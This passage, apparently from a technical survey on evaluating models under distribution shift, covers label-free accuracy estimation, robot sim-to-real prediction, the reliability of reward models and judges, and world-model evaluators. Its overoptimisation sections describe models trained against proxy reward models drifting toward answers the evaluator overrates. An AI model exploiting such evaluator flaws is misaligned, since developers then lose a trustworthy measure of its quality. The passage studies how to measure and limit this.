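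|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted small photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Re-collected ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Wildlife at new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Wildlife at new cameras (TerraInc) | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Water birds on land (Waterbirds) | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
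| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Agreement scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 data sets, and ATC did so on 19. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used heavily.

The last three rows test models on a group for which a cue learned in training points to the wrong answer. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training images are women, and Yu and colleagues note that models often say with high confidence that a blond man is not blond. Each of these test sets also contains only one class, which violates the assumption behind optimal transport and probably explains that method's strongly negative scores. CelebA's test group has just 180 images, so chance differences between models may also have weakened some correlations there.

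A good ranking does not guarantee a good estimate of the error. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimated the accuracy of networks that sort scientific papers by subject as the papers changed over time. For one network, GraphSAGE, ATC's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true accuracy but were off by 25 points on average.

ALSA, the paper's own method, uses the classifier's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. It learns a set of reference points among these scores from labelled held-out cases. Each point raises or lowers the estimated chance that a prediction with similar scores is right. A prediction whose scores are far from every reference point gets the same chance as a random guess. ALSA averages these chances to estimate accuracy. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

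| Test data | ATC | Optimal transport | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected ImageNet | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Altered handwritten digits (MNIST-M) | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office objects from other image sources (Office-31) | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

ALSA's average error stayed below 10 points on every data set that Liu and colleagues tried, although ATC was better on some. But ALSA also learns the link between scores and correctness in the training environment, so it can fail if that link changes.

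Confidence also fails to reveal when a model puts nearly everything in one class. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines confidence with how evenly the predictions spread across classes. Their preferred measure, the nuclear norm, was the most reliable in their own tests, though such measures can work poorly when some classes are much more common than others. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the nuclear norm scored above 0.7 on only 7 of the 29 data sets.

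All these methods depend on models trained in the original environment. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model with much broader training, such as CLIP. The method adjusts CLIP's confidence to the same scale as the classifier's, then blends the two models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It scores each case by how well the classifier's prediction matches the blend, then applies a threshold as in ATC.

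Across 18 comparisons, this method's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average. The next best, optimal transport with a threshold, was off by 6.7, ATC by about 8.5, importance weighting by 13.8 and disagreement between models by 14.9. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, this method was off by 2.1 points and ATC by 12. On handwritten digits, this method was off by 12.4 points and difference of confidences by 2.0.

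The second model's knowledge may contribute less to this success than expected. When Li and colleagues replaced that model's predictions with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. A broader model is most useful where its mistakes differ from the classifier's, and engineers cannot confirm that without labels.

### Predicting how a robot policy will transfer

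For robots, recorded movements can sometimes take the place of labels. In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) tried to predict which policies (rules for choosing a robot's actions) trained in a simulator would work on a real robot hand. Testing each policy on the hand is slow, so they trained a second network in the same simulator to predict how the hand and the object it held would move after each action. They tested this *dynamics model* on a fixed set of about 500 recordings from real hands. The recordings needed no labels because they already show how the hand and object moved after each action.

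The measure is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded movements:

$$T=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(\Delta s_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $\Delta s_t$ is the resulting change in state, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the dynamics model assigned to that change. A low value means the dynamics model predicts the real movements well. The method assumes that a policy will also work well where the dynamics model predicts well.

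Across nine altered simulators, the measure had an almost perfectly linear relationship with the policy's performance. On the real hand, the researchers compared three policies from one training run, giving each one 20 attempts at repeatedly turning a block. The measure fell from 80.7 to 61.6 and then 59.4, while the average number of successful turns rose from 1.6 to 3.4 and then 4.0. In another run, the measure worsened late in training, from 59.0 to 63.0, and the average fell from 3.2 turns to 2.6, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

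Like the seasonal tests of climate models, the measure is better for ranking policies than for predicting exact performance. Two older policies had values of 59.5 and 59.4, but one averaged 16.5 successful turns and the other 30.7. Values also depend on the training algorithm and the design of the dynamics model, so they are comparable only between policies with the same setup. The measure concerns only movement, so it would not detect a change in what counts as success.

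### What a small labelled sample adds

A random sample of labelled test cases gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate under any kind of shift. If the parcel classifier misclassifies 29% of cases in the second simulator, 100 labelled cases will usually give an estimate within 9 points of the true rate. This is less precise than the best label-free estimates, but it makes errors of 25 to 40 points, which ATC made on some data sets, very unlikely.

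Even 30 labels can expose a serious failure. Suppose ATC estimates an error of 5%, but the classifier is wrong on 9 of 30 randomly chosen cases. If the estimate were right, a result this bad would occur about once in 100,000 samples of this size. If the classifier had instead made no mistakes on the 30 cases, its true error would probably be below 10%.

Labels can also show which assumption to use. In the earlier example, the share of images with a visible parcel fell to 8%, and the classifier's error would be 2% under label shift and 15% under covariate shift. If the engineers check 50 of the images without a visible parcel, they should find about one successful delivery under label shift and about eight under covariate shift. They can also use the labels to correct an estimate based on model scores. If the scores are informative, this takes fewer labels than estimating the error from labels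 alone.

To estimate the overall error rate, the engineers should choose images to label at random, or record how likely each image was to be chosen and weight the results accordingly. If they label only the images on which the classifier is unsure, they will miss its confident mistakes, which confidence methods also miss.

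## Testing reward models and automated judges

Reward models and automated judges end up scoring unfamiliar cases for two reasons. First, people use them on new kinds of questions and answers, which engineers can collect in advance and test them on. Second, developers train other models to score well with them, which pushes those models' answers towards whatever the evaluator overrates. Engineers can't collect these answers until the training has begun.

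### How the evaluators work

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build one from a language model and train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better answer. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the marked answer $y^+$ beats the other answer $y^-$:

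$$P(y^+\text{ beats }y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Training minimises the average of $-\ln P$. If the marked answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, $P$ is 82% and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, $P$ is 18% and the loss is 1.70. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a score of 2.0 on one prompt need not mean the same quality as 2.0 on another.

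A judge model writes its verdict as text, often after an explanation. Some developers only prompt a general language model, while others fine-tune one on examples of correct verdicts. The usual test for both kinds of evaluator is how often they pick the better of two answers, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

Clymer and colleagues changed prompts and answers together in their 69 shifts. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues also changed each one separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). Their reward model picked the better of two English summaries of a text. To create the shifts, they machine-translated the text (the prompt), the summaries (the answers) or both into French, Spanish and German. To measure calibration, they sorted the model's choices into ten bands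 by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

| Text (the prompt) | Summaries (the answers) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy about three times as much as translating the text. The smaller drop for translated text may mean that the reward model partly ignores the text, rather than that it handles unfamiliar prompts well, because replacing the text with random words reduced accuracy less than expected. A reward model that can choose between summaries without the original text must be relying partly on how the summaries are written, so it might approve a fluent summary of the wrong text.

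LeVine and colleagues also damaged the summaries by inserting, deleting and replacing random words. With light damage, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on undamaged summaries, though the original preferences may no longer apply to badly garbled text. The overconfidence under light damage is a concern because slightly unusual answers are also hard to detect. A detector based on the reward model's scores separated translated summaries from English ones with an AUROC of only 0.73.

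### From one preference data set to another

Translation changes only the wording of a preference data set, while moving to a different data set can also change the topics, the length of the answers and the labellers' standards. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested the effect of moving between data sets on *weak-to-strong* reward models, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers study this arrangement as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

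They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the original labels from one data set, then used it to label new pairs for training an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the larger model's accuracy on three data sets about helpfulness. The last row gives the accuracy of reference models of the same size, each trained on the original labels of the data set in that column.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
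|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 68.9% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.3% | 62.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference model | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The weakly supervised models came within four points of the reference on their own data sets. But on Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18.2 points below the reference, barely better than guessing.

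Weak labels caused only part of that loss. A large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels got 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, which is still a loss of 11.7 points, so the weak labels account for the other 6.6. Across all 24 transfers that Le and colleagues tested, the average shortfall was 6.37 points, and weak labels account for only 1.15 of those. Better supervision on the original data set would therefore have closed little of the average gap.

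The averages include some cases where a model trained on a different data set did better than one trained on the data set being tested. A large Llama model trained on the original labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness data set, was right on 89.3% of that data set's test pairs. One trained on RAIL, which is less than a third of the size, was right on 96.5% of the same pairs, so its relative error was about 0.3.

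The cause of the losses is harder to identify because the data sets differ in several ways. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People supplied the preferences in those two data sets, while GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. Some of the losses may come from concept shift, where labellers for two data sets would disagree about the same pair of answers, so no reward model could agree with both.

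Le and colleagues also tried penalising the large model when its internal representations moved far from those of the original language model. For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and also helped on HelpSteer3 itself. For a Qwen model also trained on HelpSteer3, it lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 56.8%.

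### Scores computed from token probabilities

The way a reward model computes its score also affects how well it transfers. The most common design adds a scoring layer to a language model. The layer takes the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, a list of numbers $h$, and returns a weighted sum of them. Another design needs no extra layer. It compares the probability that the trained language model $\pi$ gives the answer with the probability from the model before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

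$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is a popular way to train language models on preferences, and every model trained this way can also serve as a reward model of this kind.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both designs from the same six language models on the same data. The table shows average accuracy.

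| Trained on | Tested on | Separate scoring layer | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same data set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same data set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics data set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

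Models that use token probabilities do worst when a response expresses a familiar meaning in unfamiliar words. Training raises the probability of the exact words in the preferred answer. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so other words become less likely, including words with the same meaning. A scoring layer doesn't have this problem if the language model represents the two wordings similarly.

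In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both designs to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On reworded answers, the scoring-layer models were still perfect, but the others were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always preferred the answer that disagreed.

Another explanation some researchers had suggested was that a model that scores answers by their probability might have to learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. The token-probability models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but produced none, so learning to judge routes did not require learning to produce them.

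Neither design is better in every setting. After training on chat, the token-probability models were ten points more accurate than the other design on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work.

### Judging newer models' answers

Developers often fine-tune a judge on the answers of existing models and then use it to evaluate new ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse judges perform when used this way on competition mathematics, in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

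The judges were trained in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learned to imitate explanations that ended in a correct verdict. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned to prefer those explanations to ones that ended in an incorrect verdict. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Judge | Training | Judge trained on older answers, moved from older to newer ones | Gain on newer answers from training on them instead |
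|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Supervised | −4.1 | +0.3 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | Supervised | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | Supervised | −0.9 | +1.1 |

The last column compares each judge with a reference model trained on the newer answers. With DPO, retraining recovered more than the whole loss, so the newer answers were no harder to judge and the loss came from failed transfer. The supervised Llama judge lost 4.1 points and retraining recovered only 0.3, so most of its loss came from the newer answers being harder for that kind of judge. Retraining would therefore help the DPO Llama judge, which lost 5.5 points, but barely help the supervised one, a difference that the drops alone don't show.

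Performance dropped less in the other direction. On older answers, judges trained on newer answers scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on older ones. Developers can also continue training an existing judge on newer answers. With DPO, this matched training from scratch on the newer answers to within a point for two of the three judges, but the Llama judge was 3.3 points behind.

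Judges lost more accuracy on unseen questions. Singh and colleagues compared accuracy on new answers to training questions with accuracy on new answers to unseen questions from the same source. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points for the largest judge. Because both sets of questions come from the same source, this is the ordinary gap between training and held-out cases. A judge may have memorized the solutions to problems it trained on, so reusing training questions in a benchmark is a form of leakage, even if every answer is new.

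### When the better answer depends on the user

A lawyer and a teacher may want different answers to the same question. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) built a benchmark from 1,097 tasks, each with four answers in different styles. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt for which that answer was the best of the four. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asked for an explanation to use in a community safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also had two rewordings.

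Of 24 reward models, the best at comparing pairs picked the suitable answer 70.0% of the time. It ranked that answer above all three alternatives only 49.2% of the time, and no model exceeded 49.3%. If its mistakes in the three comparisons had been independent, it would have succeeded only 34% of the time, so its mistakes tend to occur together. Even so, pairwise accuracy overstates how well the model would choose from a list.

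The benchmark also shows that some evaluators' rankings depend heavily on the wording of the request. The best reward model, which has a separate scoring layer, gave the same ranking for all three wordings 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model prompted to rank all four answers at once, had nearly the same pairwise accuracy but gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 16% of the time.

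The benchmark results also allow a comparison of scoring methods like Razin and colleagues'. A version of the language model Tulu 3 with a scoring layer was right on 62.7% of pairs, while a DPO-trained version that scores answers by token probabilities was right on 55.4%. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, so these scores may not match performance with real users. Zhou and Li did not test whether a better score on the benchmark leads to a better model after training.

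### How far optimisation moves a model

In the tests so far, the answers did not depend on the evaluator. When developers select answers or train a model for high scores, they change which answers the evaluator receives. *Goodhart's law* describes the danger: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

In training from human feedback, the usual way to measure how far a model's answers have moved is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the optimised model $\pi$ and the original model $\pi_0$:

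$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The average is over the optimised model's own answers. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. At 1 nat, an answer from the optimised model is typically about 2.7 times as likely under that model as under the original.

The simplest way to optimise against an evaluator is *best-of-n*: generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Its divergence can be calculated exactly if no two answers have the same score. Let $u$ be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For the best of $n$, values near 1 are more likely, with density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

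$$\text{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$, this is $\ln 16-15/16\approx 1.84$ nats. The result depends only on $n$, not on the evaluator's quality.

When an evaluator picks one answer from several, its accuracy on high-scoring answers matters more, even if it has only 16 to choose from. A random answer has a 1% chance of being in the evaluator's top 1%, while the highest-scoring of 16 has a 15% chance and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is almost certain to be there. A random test set of 1,000 answers contains only about ten from that top 1%, so an evaluator could be wrong about all ten and still have high accuracy on the test set.

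### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimised further against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on about 90,000 of those labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies.

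They defined distance as $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and found that the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

$R_{\text{RL}}$ applies to *reinforcement learning*, which updates the language model itself using the proxy's scores. The gold score starts at zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly it rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly it bends down later. Both coefficients depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$.

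With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-n curve gives the following scores:

| Answers generated | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, more selection raises the proxy's score but lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it successfully predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

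Random errors alone would not produce this decline. Suppose the evaluator's score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in score would then reflect better quality, and the rest would be noise. The scores would overstate the improvement, but quality would keep rising with the score. For quality to fall, the evaluator must make some other kind of error, such as badly overrating certain rare answers.

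Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a divergence of 10 nats does not indicate the same amount of optimisation under each method. Many developers penalise KL divergence during training to prevent overoptimisation. In these experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

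The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so the results would not reveal errors that they shared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to human-written ones. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence.

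### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the preference data contain $M$ comparisons, a share $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, and the divergence is at most $K$, the average gain in true quality is at most

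$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ applies even to a perfect evaluator. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, so its gain cannot exceed $1.92\sigma$. A perfect evaluator choosing the best of 16 such answers gains $1.77\sigma$ on average, which is close to that limit.

The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data gives no way to distinguish among answers that were never compared, so the best possible policy chooses the best answer that appeared in a comparison. The expected quality of the best of many draws from a normal distribution grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

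The benefit of more data therefore grows slowly. If $pM$ is 1,000, the data support about 7.6 nats of optimisation. Ten times as much data supports 9.9 nats and raises the limit on the gain by 14%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the divergence budget in line with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a budget larger than this risks overoptimisation.

The theory leaves out the important fact that a real reward model can learn from one answer about the quality of similar ones. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, so another model's scores again stood in for true quality.

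### Fresh agents and changing targets

McKinney and colleagues found in 2023 that a reward model can fail when a fresh agent is trained on it. A possible reason is that the comparisons used to train the reward model mostly covered the original agent's behaviour, and a new agent can behave differently. Testing only with the agent trained alongside the reward model can miss this failure. Engineers can test for it by freezing the reward model, training several new agents on it from different seeds, and measuring their true performance.

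In other cases, the correct output for the same input changes during training. A *critic* is a model that predicts, from a half-finished answer, how likely the finished answer is to be correct. Developers use critics to decide which steps of a long answer deserve credit. The right prediction depends on the language model that will finish the answer, so as that model improves, the same half-finished answer becomes more likely to end up correct. This is a concept shift for the critic.

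*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of critic for mathematics problems. A *discriminative* critic outputs a number directly, while a *generative* critic writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. The table shows mean squared errors in the predicted chance of success.

| Test questions | Discriminative | Generative | Reduction in error |
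|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| Harder mathematics (AIME 2024) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| Other sciences (GPQA) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic's advantage grew on unfamiliar questions. But both critics had lower errors on the harder mathematics than on questions like those in training, so the raw errors don't show how much either one degraded. Hard problems may be easier for a critic because the language model nearly always fails them, so a prediction near zero is nearly always right. Comparing both critics with reference critics trained on each test set would measure the degradation.

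Shan and colleagues trained each critic with ten seeds and found that the generative critics were also more consistent between runs. The discriminative critics' errors varied sharply between seeds and did not fall reliably as the critics grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, whereas the generative critics' errors fell with size.

Choosing the most promising of several continuations is closer to how training uses a critic. With eight options, the generative critic was right 33% of the time and the discriminative one 20%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

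Shan and colleagues handled the changing target by including the language model's size and recent success rate in the generative critic's prompt and by continuing to train the critic alongside the language model. GPT-5's general ability did not make up for its lack of this training. Given the same information about the language model, it had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained critic with 8 billion parameters.

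These results concern critics for mathematics, so they do not show that generative evaluators are better in general. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, large language models prompted to rank answers were no more accurate than a small reward model with a scoring layer, and were much less consistent.

### Measuring the gap that optimisation creates

To measure this kind of gap, engineers need labels for the answers that optimisation produces. They can freeze the evaluator, save copies of the language model at several stages of training, and have each copy answer the same new prompts. They then label a random sample of answers from each stage and plot the average evaluator score and average true quality against $d$. They should make a separate plot for each optimisation method, because the same distance can reflect different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

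For best-of-n, one pool of answers can cover many stages. Suppose the engineers have $N$ answers to a prompt, sorted from the lowest evaluator score to the highest, and know the true quality $q_i$ of each. If they drew $n$ of these at random and kept the one with the highest score, its expected quality would be

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,q_i$$

The fraction is the probability that answer $i$ is in the draw and has the highest score. Suppose four answers, ordered from lowest to highest evaluator score, have true qualities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The expected quality is 0.55 for a single random answer, 0.65 for the best of two, 0.60 for the best of three and 0.50 for the best of four. The evaluator ranks most pairs correctly, but the answer it scores highest has a quality of only 0.5, so selecting from all four does worse than choosing at random. Averaging the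 expected quality for each draw size over many prompts shows whether the problem is general.

The evaluator may only have random errors if true quality rises more slowly than its score, but if true quality falls while the score rises, further optimisation does harm. Measuring the evaluator's accuracy on pairs of answers from each stage of training is also useful. Late in training, the answers may all be good and so hard to rank, so the engineers also need a reference evaluator trained on labelled pairs from that stage.

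Small samples can hide the stage where quality peaks. With 200 answers labelled right or wrong at each stage, each estimate is accurate only to within about 7 percentage points. Using the same prompts at every stage makes the comparison more precise. If the engineers choose the stage with the highest measured quality, they should test it again on new prompts.

The labels must also come from a source that does not share the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator and the labeller both overrate long, confident answers, both their scores will rise while true quality falls. Where possible, engineers should use checks that don't depend on anyone's impression of an answer, such as running the code or comparing a solution with a known result.

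## Testing learned evaluators of robot behaviour

Testing a robot policy on real hardware is slow because someone has to supervise the robot and reset the scene after each attempt. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one evaluation in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. Developers can replace some of this testing with learned evaluators. One kind is a learned simulator, usually called a *world model*, which generates a video of what the robot would do. Another is a reward predictor, which scores images of what the robot has already done.

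### How a world model scores a policy

1. The world model receives a real image of the starting scene.
2. The policy chooses a few actions from that image and a written instruction.
3. The world model predicts the images that would follow those actions.
4. The policy chooses its next actions from the predicted images, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends.
5. A judge watches the generated video and decides whether the robot succeeded. The judge may be a person or a language model that accepts images.

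The policy's predicted success rate is the share of generated attempts that the judge passes. Generating attempts this way is called *closed-loop* because the policy reacts to the generated images. In the simpler *replay* arrangement, the world model receives the actions that the policy took in a real attempt, and the policy is not given the generated images.

Errors can come from the repeated predictions, the actions and the judge. Each predicted image becomes an input to the next prediction, so small mistakes build up. Each attempt that Ma and colleagues generated has 20 to 30 segments. If each segment had a 1% chance of losing an important fact, such as whether the gripper still holds the cup, 22% of 25-segment attempts would lose at least one. With a 5% chance per segment, 72% would.

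World models have trouble with the actions of a policy under test because their training videos mostly show successful demonstrations, while the policy often fails. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a separate network to infer the robot's actions from each generated video, then compared them with the actions the world model had received. For OSCAR, an existing world model, the error was 0.445 on successful attempts and 0.712 on failed ones. An early version of their own world model, HF-WM, showed a cup hanging in the air after the gripper had let go.

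The judge can also rate a video incorrectly, and agreement figures can hide this. Ma and colleagues trained a judge to rate generated attempts from 0 to 3. A rating of 2 or 3 means that the generated attempt had the same outcome as the real one, and a rating of 0 or 1 means that it did not. On more than 5,000 videos, the judge's rating matched the human rating exactly 88% of the time and was within one level of it 99% of the time. But ratings of 1 and 2 are only one level apart, so the 99% includes some cases where the two ratings imply different outcomes.

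### Measuring agreement with real success rates

Suppose engineers have tested $K$ policies both on a real robot and in a world model. Let $s_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $\hat s_i$ its predicted success rate. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(\hat s_i-\bar{\hat s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat s_i-\bar{\hat s})^2}}$$

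It is 1 when the predicted rates lie on a rising straight line against the real ones. The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how costly the ranking mistakes are:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1K\sum_{i}\max_{j\ne i}\;|s_i-s_j|\;\mathbb{1}\big[(\hat s_i>\hat s_j)\ne(s_i>s_j)\big]$$

For each policy, engineers find the other policies that the world model misranks against it and take the largest real difference in success rate. They then average these differences over all the policies. Misranking two nearly equal policies therefore adds little to the average.

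In this invented example, two world models each evaluate three policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Correlation | MMRV | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 20% | 40% | 45% | | | |
| First world model | 60% | 70% | 72.5% | 1.00 | 0 | 32.5 points |
| Second world model | 20% | 45% | 40% | 0.93 | 0.033 | 3.3 points |

The first world model shows every real success as a success, but it also shows half of each policy's failures as successes. Its predicted success rates are therefore too high, even though they correlate perfectly with the real ones. It would be useful for choosing the best policy but dangerous for deciding whether that policy is reliable enough to use.

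### Conflicting results

Tu and colleagues tested HF-WM on six policies from RoboArena, a public ranking of robot policies. Each policy had made a real attempt in the same 90 sessions. HF-WM generated videos from the first image and the policy's actions in each session, and GPT-5 judged them. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the average error was 2.4 points. The MMRV was only 0.002, entirely due to a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90.

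Six policies are too few to determine the correlation precisely. The standard approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.983)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{6-3}}\right)$$

or about 0.85 to 1.00. The calculation treats the six policies as a random sample from a larger population with roughly bell-shaped success rates. More sessions would barely narrow the interval, much as more test cases do little when the main variation is between environments.

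Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report much weaker agreement in *WorldFailBench*. They tested seven existing world models on 20 tasks for a two-armed robot, with five policies and 50 attempts per policy on each task. They took the true outcomes from an ordinary physics simulator, where they could also rerun the same policies to see how much agreement chance variation would allow. They calculated correlations separately for each task and averaged them. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

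| Compared with the first simulator run | Success rates | Kinds of failure | Stages of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second simulator run | 0.942 | 0.814 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.402 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim | 0.260 | 0.239 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.191 | 0.095 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.102 | −0.123 |

A single correlation of 0.597 from five policies would have a 95% interval of about −0.60 to 0.97. The average over 20 tasks should be steadier, although every task uses the same five policies.

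### Why the studies might differ

| | HF-WM study | WorldFailBench |
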